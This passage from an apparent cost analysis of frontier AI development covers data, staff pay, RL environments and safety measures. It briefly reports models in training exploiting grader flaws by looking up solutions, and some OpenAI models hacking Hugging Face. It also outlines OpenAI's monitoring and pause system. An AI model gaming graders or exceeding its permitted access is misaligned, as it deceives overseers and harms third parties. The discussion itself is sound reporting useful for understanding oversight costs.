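An estimate needs this allowance only if it starts from the price of a single successful run. Denain and Wu's R&D totals already include failed jobs and models that companies never released. Multiplying the cost of a final run by 10, to match OpenAI's ratio, and then adding 43% for failures counts some failures twice.

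### What better hardware changes

Better hardware reduces losses from interruptions more directly than it reduces other losses. If each chip does more work, a run of fixed size needs fewer chips and fails less often, and each lost hour of computation is cheaper. Frontier developers give up much of this gain by building larger clusters. Tootoonchian named fault tolerance as the first thing OpenAI would need for the next tenfold increase in scale.

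Instability wastes both chip time and staff time. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of repeating three days of training, but they do not help an engineer find one faulty machine among thousands.

Cheaper hardware lowers *C* but does not change *p*. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation after a year, the $200 million run costs $134 million and its expected cost is $192 million, still 43% more than the cost of a run certain to work. Raising *p* requires knowing more about which designs and data will work at full size.

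## Costing the data

Company accounts rarely show data as a separate cost. In Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, payments to data suppliers probably fall under "other", in-house writers' wages under staff, and the chips used to filter text under R&D compute.

PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions a leaked OpenAI forecast of $500 million in one year for acquiring training data, a cost the company expected to fall. If the year was 2025, that was about 6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. If it was 2026, it was under 3% of the $19 billion projected for that year, according to Barber and Denain in an Epoch AI newsletter.

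### Web text

Most pretraining text comes from the public internet, where programs called crawlers follow links and save pages. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) puts the cost of this text at virtually nothing. The text also takes up little storage. At four bytes per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 come to about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

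Developers spend their money on choosing which text to keep. Staff write filters, run them over the raw pages, and train small models to see whether the filters helped. Cheaper chips lower the cost of the runs, and AI agents can write much of the filtering code. The remaining cost is the time of the people who decide which text is worth having. Patel and Han's twelvefold gain from better public datasets suggests that these decisions matter a great deal.

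The supply of free training data could shrink. Kandpal and Raffel cite research showing that more and more websites ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away, and a news report that the crawlers routinely ignore these requests. A developer that respects the requests has less text to choose from, though current datasets still use only a small part of the text on the web.

### What the text would cost to write

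Kandpal and Raffel wanted to know what developers would owe if they had to pay people to write their training data from scratch. They studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and chose assumptions that would make the answer too low. Their imaginary writer types 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

*cost of a dataset* = *words* ÷ 1,800 × $3.85

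At $2.14 per thousand words, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150 and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, not counting printing.

Even so, the data cost at least ten times as much as the training for every model in the study. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. As a check on the second figure, counting each of DeepSeek's tokens as a word gives a data cost of $31.7 billion, or 5,700 times the $5.576 million training cost that DeepSeek reported. Tokens are usually a little shorter than words, which might lower the estimate to $24 billion.

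The comparison leaves out experiments because Kandpal and Raffel based their training costs on the method of Cottier and colleagues, which covers the final run and, for a few models, staff. If GPT-4's total R&D compute cost ten times as much as its final run, the ratio drops from 300 to about 30. That is still far too large for a reasonable change in the assumed wage to reverse the comparison.

Nobody pays this price, as Kandpal and Raffel acknowledge. The "should" in their title is a moral claim, and they argue that companies earning money from people's writing owe those people something. They also give the counterargument that a software engineer who learns a technique from a blog post and gets a promotion doesn't owe the blogger a share of the raise, and a model that learns from text may be no different. Compulsory payment could also leave only the richest companies able to develop models.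 For eight of the ten developers they examined, the data would cost more than a tenth of annual revenue, and for three it would cost more than all of it.

The figure is also a poor measure of cost for economic reasons, because the text already exists, its authors mostly wrote it for other reasons, and many developers can copy it without using it up. A developer that had to commission every word would buy far fewer. Kandpal and Raffel cite a study in which models trained four times on the same text lost little quality, so DeepSeek might have bought a quarter of the words for about $8 billion. The estimate is useful for judging how large the bill could get if courts or governments made developers pay authors, a bill that better chips would not reduce.

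### Licences and the authors' settlement

Some owners of text do charge for it. Kandpal and Raffel list licensing agreements, without prices, between AI developers and The Atlantic, Reuters, Wiley, Vox Media and Reddit, and a six-year agreement between OpenAI and the image library Shutterstock. If OpenAI's $500 million forecast covers licences as well as paid experts, its licence fees for the year must be less than that.

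The price a data owner can charge depends on the buyer's alternatives. A developer can crawl the text and risk a lawsuit, or use text whose authors have released it for free reuse. Collections of freely reusable text contain hundreds of billions to trillions of words, which is enough to train a small model but less than DeepSeek used. Cheaper chips and AI labour have little effect on the price of a licence, except where a developer can generate a substitute for the data.

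Anthropic's settlement with a group of authors shows how expensive the other route can be. According to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that Anthropic had broken the law by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library". A trial could have led to damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books.

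Per book, that is 20 times what Kandpal and Raffel's typist would earn for a novel. In total, it equals three years of data spending at OpenAI's forecast rate. It is also far more than the books' retail price. At an illustrative $20 a copy, all 482,000 would have cost Anthropic under $10 million, and 7 million books would have cost $140 million.

The settlement was therefore a penalty for how Anthropic obtained the books, and a newcomer that buys its copies can leave it out of the budget. The settlement can also distort estimates based on Anthropic's accounts. If the company recorded the whole sum in 2025, this one-time charge made up 28% of that year's $5.3 billion in costs other than compute.

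Some legal risk recurs. Authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement are still suing Anthropic, and copyright owners have brought dozens of similar cases against technology companies. Another court could decide that training itself requires permission. A developer can set money aside for this or pay for licences it may not need, and neither expense falls as hardware improves.

### Experts who write and grade

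Post-training requires data that is scarce on the web, such as a doctor's judgement of which of two answers is safer. Specialist firms recruit experts to produce this data and sell it to developers. Their revenues are the best public evidence of what developers pay for it.

Sacra estimates that Surge AI had annualised revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 and that its growth came mainly from about 12 frontier developers. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives $1.4 billion for 2025. Estimates of 2024 revenue for its rival Scale AI range from $870 million in TBPN Digest (2025) to over $1.4 billion from SemiAnalysis. In 2024 the two firms together sold perhaps $2.1 billion to $2.6 billion of services to all their customers, while OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on R&D compute.

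The newest figures are for Mercor, which organises lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates to write and grade answers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly took in 4.16 billion yuan in half a year, more than all of last year") (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's account of a financial document. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, and 91% of it, about $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models. Anthropic spent 16 times as much on compute in the same six months. But Mercor's sales were growing quickly, and its June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year.

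Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, so the price of its work depends mostly on what an expert can earn elsewhere. Demand may push that price up. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. He was announcing a $750 million fundraising, which gave him an incentive to say so, but the reasoning is sensible. Once a model can answer a general practitioner's questions, only a specialist's corrections can improve it. Mercor also wants to sell to Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, so there may be more buyers for the same specialists.

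AI labour is already cutting the other third. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries. Its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and it expects 56% by 2030. At that margin, direct costs would take 44 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 67. Customers save only if Mercor lowers its prices. Developers have responded by hiring their own data teams, which avoids the vendor's margin and keeps their training plans private.

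### Reinforcement-learning environments

For reinforcement learning, developers buy environments, which are automatically scored tasks. Barber and Denain, who spoke or wrote to 18 people in the industry, distinguish the setting from the task. The setting might be a copy of a spreadsheet program. The task is an instruction, such as making a table of revenue by region, plus a grader that checks the result against a correct one.

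Most tasks reportedly cost $200 to $2,000, though rare software-engineering tasks reach $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 300 tasks, a $20,000 copy adds about $67 to each task and a $300,000 copy adds $1,000.

Buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use of a task. A developer that accepts tasks its competitors also have can therefore spend 75–80% less on them. This saving matters more to an organisation with a fixed target than to one trying to stay ahead.

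Total spending is uncertain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the venture-capital firm Wing, puts Anthropic's actual spending with coding and computer-use vendors at tens of millions of dollars a year. The estimates could both be right if most of the money was going elsewhere, such as to in-house teams, but a discussed budget is weak evidence of actual spending. At the prices above, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

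Copying websites is routine software work, which is why the developers outsourced it, and AI agents should make it cheaper. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many useless environments already existed because people had let AI write buggy copies, though agents have improved since then. Writing good tasks is harder to hand over, because a model in training will find any flaw in the grader. It might look up the solution or open a later version of the code where the bug is already fixed. Closing these loopholes takes many rounds of testing, and several interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

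### The cost of 10,000 expert tasks

Barber and Denain's price range implies that 10,000 tasks would cost a developer between $2 million and $20 million. Estimating the cost from working hours and wages shows what determines where the total falls in that range.

- The wage is $75 an hour, which is the $150,000 midpoint of Cottier and colleagues' base salaries for AI researchers divided by 2,000 working hours.
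- Writing and testing a task takes five hours. This is an assumption.
- A second expert checks half the tasks, at two hours each. This is also an assumption.
- The vendor pays experts two thirds of what it charges, as Mercor does.

Writing the tasks takes 50,000 hours and checking them takes 10,000. At $75 an hour, the experts earn $4.5 million and the developer pays $6.75 million, or $675 a task.

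| Case | Expert hours | Paid to experts ($m) | Price to developer ($m) | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 60,000 | 4.5 | 6.8 | $675 |
| Wage of $50 | 60,000 | 3.0 | 4.5 | $450 |
| Wage of $150 | 60,000 | 9.0 | 13.5 | $1,350 |
| Every task checked | 70,000 | 5.3 | 7.9 | $788 |
| Every task checked, one in five rejected | 87,500 | 6.6 | 9.8 | $984 |

The $50 wage is the top of the 2023 range for data annotation that Kandpal and Raffel cite. The base case assumes six hours per task, which is at least consistent with the market. At $75 an hour, and after Mercor's share, prices of $200 to $2,000 per task pay for 1.8 to 17.8 hours of expert time. In the last row, strict checking raises the price by almost half, partly because the developer pays for 12,500 tasks to get 10,000 good ones.

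Using the tasks costs more than buying them. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, estimates in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, each about 500,000 tokens long. At $15 per million tokens, that costs $480 per task. If the developer uses each task in five training runs, the total is $2,400 per task, or $24 million for 10,000 tasks. Experts cost another $6.75 million, or 22% of the combined $30.75 million. If chips improve by 1.49x a year and nothing else changes, the compute costs $7.3 million after three years and the experts' share rises to 48%.

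Mechanize concludes instead that developers should buy better tasks. Suppose 50% of the $200 tasks are usable, compared with 90% of the $1,000 tasks, and the developer can't tell which are usable until it has trained on them. With $2,400 of compute per task, each usable task costs $5,200 if the developer buys the $200 tasks and about $3,800 if it buys the $1,000 tasks. The $1,000 tasks are the better buy if compute costs more than $800 per task.

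This conclusion depends on the price of compute, and a company selling tasks benefits from a high estimate. A developer with its own chips may well pay less than $15 per million tokens. At $3, the compute cost falls to $480 a task, and the cheap tasks become the better choice. Cheaper chips could therefore lower the data bill indirectly, because wasting compute on bad tasks would cost less. Longer attempts have the opposite effect. Mechanize cites Epoch AI's observation that their length has been growing fivefold a year, which is much faster than chips improve.

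### Where machines replace paid work

With synthetic data, a model writes the answers instead of an expert. The model attempts a question many times, an automatic check picks out the correct attempts, and the developer trains on those. The check can be a software test, a comparison with a known numerical answer, or a second model that grades against written criteria. An expert still has to write the question and the check, but each question can yield many answers.

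The saving depends on how often the model succeeds:

*cost of a correct answer* = *cost of an attempt* ÷ *success rate*

An attempt of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million costs $7.50. If the model succeeds half the time, a correct answer costs $15. If it succeeds 2% of the time, about the lowest rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees thought worth training on, a correct answer costs $375, the same as five hours of an expert's time at $75 an hour. Cheaper chips lower the cost of each attempt, so every year there are more questions that a model can answer for less than an expert, though the hardest questions will be the last to reach that point.

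Checking errors also do the most harm on hard questions. Suppose the automatic check wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers. If the model succeeds at a task half the time, 1,000 attempts produce 500 correct answers and 5 accepted bad ones, too few to matter. At a 2% success rate, they produce 20 correct answers and about 10 accepted bad ones, so a third of the training examples are wrong. Developers then need either a much better check or a person to read the answers.

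In fields where expertise is rare, the model seldom succeeds, and few people can tell when it has. Hiring experts does not fully solve this, because contractors may quietly use AI themselves, and the buyer then pays expert rates for synthetic data. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain about this.

Taste is difficult to automate even where a check exists. Programs that pass the same software tests get the same test-based score, even if some are much easier to maintain. A second model can also grade the design, but somebody has to write down what good design means, and a grader with the same blind spots as the model in training will not correct them.

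Other work has no answer to check, such as advising a client whether to settle a lawsuit or comforting a patient. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a rough idea of how much of the economy lacks automatic tests. The company mapped 29 public benchmarks onto 923 occupations and found that only 208 have a task with at least five test questions. Those included 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. The count misses developers' private tests, and Mercor makes money by filling gaps in test coverage, but the pattern matches training's move from mathematics and code to office work.

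Even good tasks lose their value as models learn to solve them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A developer with a fixed target can stop buying tasks at that point, but a leading developer has to replace them with harder ones, for which synthetic answers are most expensive and automatic checks least reliable. The leading developer's data bill can therefore keep rising even while machines take over most of the work that experts did the year before.

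## Costing the researchers and engineers

The experts who write training tasks mostly work by the hour for outside firms. A developer's own staff decide which tasks to buy, which experiments to run and when to stop a run that is going wrong, and they cost far more per person. Their part of the budget is a product of a few numbers:

*R&D staff cost* = *average headcount* × (*cash pay* + *share pay*) × *R&D staff's part of total pay*

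No developer publishes all of these, but Anthropic's prospectus gives enough to estimate everything except the last.

### Anthropic's wage bill

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts the third-quarter cost at $106,920 per employee per month, which is $1.7 billion divided by 5,300 people over three months. At that rate, each employee costs $1.28 million a year.

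The true figure is higher, because many of the 5,300 joined partway through the quarter. If the workforce grew at a steady 8.6% a month between the two dates, it averaged about 4,700 people over the quarter, and each employee cost about $1.4 million a year.

Most of this was share-based pay. Anthropic's adjusted margins imply about $1.1 billion of it in the quarter, which leaves $0.6 billion for salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. Per person, that is roughly $0.9 million a year in shares and $0.5 million in cash.

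The first-half accounts support the cash figure. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's cash pay was $510 million higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. On the same assumption about hiring, its average headcount was about 2,050 higher. If existing staff's cash pay did not change, each additional person cost about $250,000 for the six months, or $500,000 a year.

Share pay rose by $1.9 billion over the same period, almost four times the increase in cash pay. Companies generally value a share award on the day they grant it and spread that value over the years the employee must stay to collect it. An employee whose shares then triple in value receives three times what the company recorded, at the expense of the other shareholders.

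Anthropic's $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations is separate from the $1.7 billion. If the promise of matching helped to recruit people, some of the charge is also a staff cost, and including all of it would more than double the staff bill for the quarter.

These figures make older estimates look low. Cottier and colleagues assumed median pay of $330,000 in 2024, including equity, which is less than a quarter of the Anthropic figure. For most models, they also assumed that each named contributor had typically spent a fifth of their time on the project. At that share, a model with 200 contributors and a year of development would take 40 person-years, costing $13 million at their pay rate and $56 million at Anthropic's. But they thought the share could be anywhere from 5% to 80%, or 10 to 160 person-years, so the amount of labour is even less certain than the pay rate.

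### OpenAI and two cheaper companies

OpenAI's share pay averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Fortune (2026), implying a total of about $6.0 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts share pay at 46.2% of revenue, which also gives about $6.0 billion when applied to TechSpot's revenue figure of $13.07 billion.

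Cash pay adds to this. In August 2025, OpenAI gave some researchers and engineers one-time bonuses of up to several million dollars each, according to CTech, an Israeli technology news site. If cash pay averaged $500,000, as at Anthropic, OpenAI's staff cost about $8 billion in 2025. That is nearly a quarter of the $34 billion of spending that *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reported from the company's audited accounts.

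OpenAI's British arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). That is around $3 million, 50% more than the estimate for the whole company. A small office with a high proportion of researchers could produce such a figure, so it may be a poor guide to staff costs across the company.

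MiniMax and Z.ai paid far less. Their prospectuses list 385 and 883 employees, respectively, at the end of the periods for which Epoch AI gives staff costs.

| Company and period | Staff cost ($m) | Headcount | Cost per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 538 | 1,200 | $0.9 million |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 3,152 | 3,300 | $1.9 million |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | 1,700 | 4,700 | $1.4 million |
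| OpenAI, 2025, assuming $500,000 in cash | 8,000 | 4,000 | $2.0 million |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 48 | 385 | $0.17 million |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 72 | 883 | $0.16 million |

Anthropic's cost per person fell in the third quarter because total share pay barely changed while the company kept hiring.

The pay behind all these averages is very unevenly distributed. If 50 of OpenAI's 4,000 employees each received $20 million in shares, they would take a sixth of the total, and the average for everybody else would be under $1.3 million.

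### The part that belongs to R&D

OpenAI reports R&D as a separate expense, which rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. Subtracting R&D compute from this expense does not give the cost of staff. Subtracting Epoch AI's $9 billion projection for 2025 leaves about $10 billion, which is probably more than OpenAI spent on its entire staff, including the people who sell ChatGPT. Either OpenAI spent more on compute than projected, or the expense includes other large items, such as data.

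Counting staff is a better way to estimate the cost of researchers and engineers. About three quarters of the staff at both MiniMax and Z.ai worked in R&D. The share is probably lower at Anthropic and OpenAI, which have many more customers to support. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of both companies' job postings, which can be used to compare the number of research and engineering jobs with the number in sales. Californian employers also have to state a pay range in their job advertisements, though it covers salary and not shares. Job postings show whom a company plans to hire, so they will give a misleading picture of its current staff if it is expanding one department faster than the others.

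Researchers also earn more than most of their colleagues. If half the staff work on R&D and earn twice as much as the other half, they receive two thirds of the pay. On those assumptions, R&D staff cost Anthropic about $1.1 billion in the third quarter, or $4.5 billion a year.

### Why cheaper computing can raise pay

*The Economics of Superstars* (Rosen, 1981) gives two reasons why a few performers earn enormous sums while others who are almost as good earn little. Audiences do not accept several mediocre performances in place of an outstanding one, and a performer can reach a much larger audience with about the same effort. A small advantage in talent is then worth a great deal, because its value is multiplied by the size of the audience.

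A researcher's good judgment is worth more to a company that spends more on compute. Choosing which of two designs to scale up takes about as much thought for a $1 million run as for a $1 billion run. Suppose one research lead's choices get 1% more out of the company's compute than the next-best candidate's would. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, so that advantage would have been worth about $4 million that year. By the first half of 2026, the company was using at least $12 billion of compute a year for purposes other than serving customers, and the same advantage would have been worth at least $120 million a year.

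The argument holds even if people differ only slightly in ability. *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) estimated that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016%. At large companies, that was enough to justify paying the best several times as much. In the paper's model, pay also depends on the size of rival companies, which make competing offers. If every leading AI developer doubles its compute budget, each has to pay more just to keep its staff.

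Cheaper chips could also raise researchers' pay. In the research equation that Tadepalli uses, an extra researcher contributes more when there is more computation per person. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation and the company's staff and compute budget stay the same, the extra researcher's contribution rises by 20% (1.49^0.45). Employers competing for a limited number of researchers could bid pay up by that much.

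Anthropic's accounts can be used for a rough test of the equation. EconoTimes reports that the company spent $2.334 billion on compute in the first half of 2025 and $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. Compute spending per employee rose about 1.4x, and computation per employee rose about 2.1x after allowing for better chips. The equation predicts that pay should have risen by 1.4x, but the average cost of an employee rose by 2.2x. Although the test uses estimated headcounts and includes compute for serving customers, the gap is wide enough to suggest that something besides productivity pushed up pay.

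For a developer with a fixed target, researchers' good judgement becomes less valuable as chips improve. If the cost of compute for its project falls from $100 million to $67 million, saving 1% of it is worth $0.67 million instead of $1 million. The developer may still have to offer high pay, because the leading developers are bidding for the same people.

### How much of the pay is rent

Economists use the word rent for the part of someone's pay above the minimum that would keep them in the work. Suppose a researcher would work on AI for as little as $400,000 a year, but two leading companies bid the salary up to $1.5 million. The extra $1.1 million is rent, because the research would still get done if both companies offered less. But it is a real cost to the company that hires the researcher, who would otherwise go to its rival. A newcomer can avoid paying it only by hiring someone the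 leading companies are not trying to recruit.

Some of the pay at the leading companies looks like economic rent. OpenAI's share pay per employee was about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before they went public, according to The Decoder, and as a share of revenue it was nearly eight times the average of 18 such companies. OpenAI could afford this because investors valued it highly. At the reported valuation of $830 billion, $6 billion of share pay gives away 0.7% of the company a year. A startup worth $2 billion that gave 100 people the same awards per person would give away 7.5%.

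The Chinese companies offer the best evidence that capable staff can cost less. Z.ai paid about an eighth as much per person as Anthropic. Yet by October 2026 its GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Lower wages in China account for part of the difference in pay, so an American or European newcomer could not expect to pay as little.

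DeepSeek, the usual example of a small, inexpensive team, shows that a developer can do without famous researchers, but not that good researchers are cheap. Its technical report for V3 credits about 200 people, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in 2024 that the people behind the previous model were mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities. At MiniMax's rates, 200 people would cost about $33 million a year, six times the reported cost of V3's final training run. But SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had offered some candidates more than $1.3 million.

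After its disappointing Llama 4 models, Meta reportedly tried to recruit researchers with very large pay packages in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and the New York Times reported an offer of about $250 million over four years to a 24-year-old researcher. Less than a year later, Meta delayed its Avocado model because it trailed Google's Gemini 3.0. Kabir reports that a researcher whose package was said to be worth more than $1 billion left Meta in September 2026, after one year.

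Inflection AI is a less clear-cut case. Two of its founders came from Google DeepMind, and the startup raised $1.3 billion in 2023. By its own account, its last model under them came close to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. Microsoft then hired those two founders and most of the staff. Inflection's staff could build a strong model, but the company had too few customers to pay for the next one.

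Star researchers may still be valuable despite these cases. Patel and colleagues traced the failure of Meta's Behemoth to design choices that Meta had not properly tested, and a better research lead might have caught them. But an employer cannot easily tell beforehand whose judgement is 1% better, so some of the money goes to people who were merely lucky or well known. A leading developer that spends billions on compute can afford many such mistakes, while one of these offers would use up a newcomer's $100 million budget.

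### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Companies also pay experienced staff for knowledge that is hard to get otherwise. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. The design was public, yet nobody in his study built a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Often neither side knew which details mattered, so nobody had written them down.

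Large training runs have the same problem. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B records which learning rates the engineers tried and when they restarted. Engineers find it much harder to write down how they decide that a strange loss curve will recover without intervention. They learn to tell false alarms from real faults by working on earlier runs.

The expected-cost formula for failed runs gives a rough value for this experience. Suppose a newcomer plans a $200 million run with a 70% chance of success, and hiring someone who has worked on such runs would raise it to 80%. The expected cost falls from $286 million to $250 million, so the hire is worth up to $36 million. For a $10 million run, the same improvement is worth $1.8 million, not much more than a year of average pay at Anthropic.

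Knowledge spreads when people change jobs. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and three years later its Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on most of the tests that Anthropic published. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law prevents people from taking documents and code, but not from taking what they have learned about which ideas failed.

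Share awards delay the spread of employees' knowledge to rivals. An employee who has to stay four years to collect a full award loses part of it by leaving after one, so some of the pay is for this delay. Leading developers have the most reason to pay for it. A developer that publishes its methods, as the Allen Institute does, has little to protect and can leave that part out of its budget.

Fast hiring also dilutes experience. The investor Paul Kedrosky puts the median tenure of Anthropic's employees at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Steady growth from 940 to 5,300 people implies a median of about eight months, before allowing for departures. Few of the newer employees can have seen a frontier model through from the first experiments to release at Anthropic, although some will have done so elsewhere.

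### How many people a training effort needs

The leading developers built their earlier models with far fewer people. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, a month before it released GPT-4, and that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees that year. These totals include lawyers, salespeople and managers, so the technical teams were smaller.

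Repeating a training run takes fewer people than doing it the first time, because an organisation that knows how to do it has to redo little of the original work. Training GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people, but in OpenAI's published conversation about it, a member of the team estimated that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4 from scratch. They would have OpenAI's software, data and chips, as well as colleagues to ask, so the estimate does not apply to starting a new laboratory.

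The table shows the annual cost, in millions of dollars, of three team sizes at three prices per person. The lowest price is roughly what MiniMax and Z.ai paid, the middle is Anthropic's cash pay without shares, and the highest is Anthropic's full cost.

| Team | $165,000 each | $500,000 each | $1.4 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, retraining a known model inside an experienced company | 1.7 | 5 | 14 |
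| 200 people, about the number credited on DeepSeek-V3 | 33 | 100 | 280 |
| 375 people, all of OpenAI before GPT-4 | 62 | 188 | 525 |

A newcomer outside China should probably start from the middle price. It has to match the salaries engineers can get elsewhere, but its shares are unlikely to be worth as much as Anthropic's, so candidates who want $1 million a year in shares will mostly go to Anthropic. A public laboratory may have to pay less than $500,000 because of civil-service pay scales. It would then depend on people who prefer the work or the location, or who care about the purpose. Such people exist, but nobody has shown that a public laboratory could find 200 of them with experience of large training runs.

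## Costing coordination, safety, security and long contracts

Hiring 200 people costs a company more than their salaries. Staff have to keep one another informed, and the company has to protect its models from theft and misuse, satisfy regulators and promise suppliers money years ahead. These costs are part of wages, compute and lost time, so company accounts rarely show them separately.

### Coordination

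Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that people and months are interchangeable only when the workers don't need to talk to one another. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, which is 1,225 pairs for a group of 50 and 124,750 for a group of 500.

If every pair needs five minutes a week, each person in the group of 50 spends about four hours a week on coordination, or 10% of a 40-hour week. In the group of 500 it takes almost 42 hours, which leaves no time for work. Total useful work peaks at about 240 people, who get as much done as 120 people would if they had nothing to coordinate. Brooks wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", and he blamed both coordination and the time that experienced staff spend teaching newcomers.

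No organisation has everyone talk to everyone. If the 500 people form 50 teams of ten, and only the team leads talk across teams, the number of pairs falls to 3,475. At five minutes each, coordination takes about 3% of working time, or $7 million a year if each person costs $500,000 a year. Brooks proposed small teams in which one person designs and the others support the designer. With teams of ten, a 200-person project needs only 20 designers to agree, who form 190 pairs instead of the 19,900 among all 200 people.

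Small teams help only if the work can be divided into independent parts. In ordinary software, two teams can agree on how their parts connect and then ignore each other's details. Training a model is harder to divide because a change to the data can alter which settings work, and a fault in one team's software can look like another team's mistake. The faulty summation function in OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run, for example, caused several problems that seemed unrelated. Cheaper chips do not make the work easier to divide, and a team that runs more experiments has more results to discuss.

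### Pauses and monitoring

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes in unusual detail what its safety and security measures cost. Some of OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the company had already restricted work on Astra. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it hardened their training environments. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads could not restart until engineers had moved them to more isolated systems. OpenAI mentioned "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure.

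The chips left idle during the two-week pause cost roughly between $15 million and $730 million. The upper figure is two weeks of the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2026, and assumes that every research chip stood idle. The lower figure assumes that the pause cut chip use by about 2%, as the restrictions on Astra had cut OpenAI's total chip use.

Delaying the release may be the larger cost. At the rates of price decline that Thompson reports, a model released two weeks late sells for 6% to 8.5% less.

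OpenAI also expanded the systems that watch its models. Detectors read a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, though the figure varies widely between workloads. (Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its parameters.)

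The 20% applies only to monitored inference, not the whole compute bill. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model, and for all tool use by Astra. If a developer spends $100 million a year on R&D compute and monitored inference takes 30% of it, monitoring adds $6 million. The monitored share can be much higher within a single reinforcement-learning run. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, generating attempts used 87% of the post-training energy, so monitoring all of them at OpenAI's rate would add about 17% to that energy.

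Monitoring runs on chips, so it gets cheaper as they do, but it still adds to the cost of whatever the developer runs. Cheaper chips do not lower the cost of the people who respond to alerts. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams for the most serious alerts and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Keeping one person from each team on duty around the clock would take about 13 full-time staff, or about $6 million a year at $500,000 each. The cost would be lower if staff did other work while on call.

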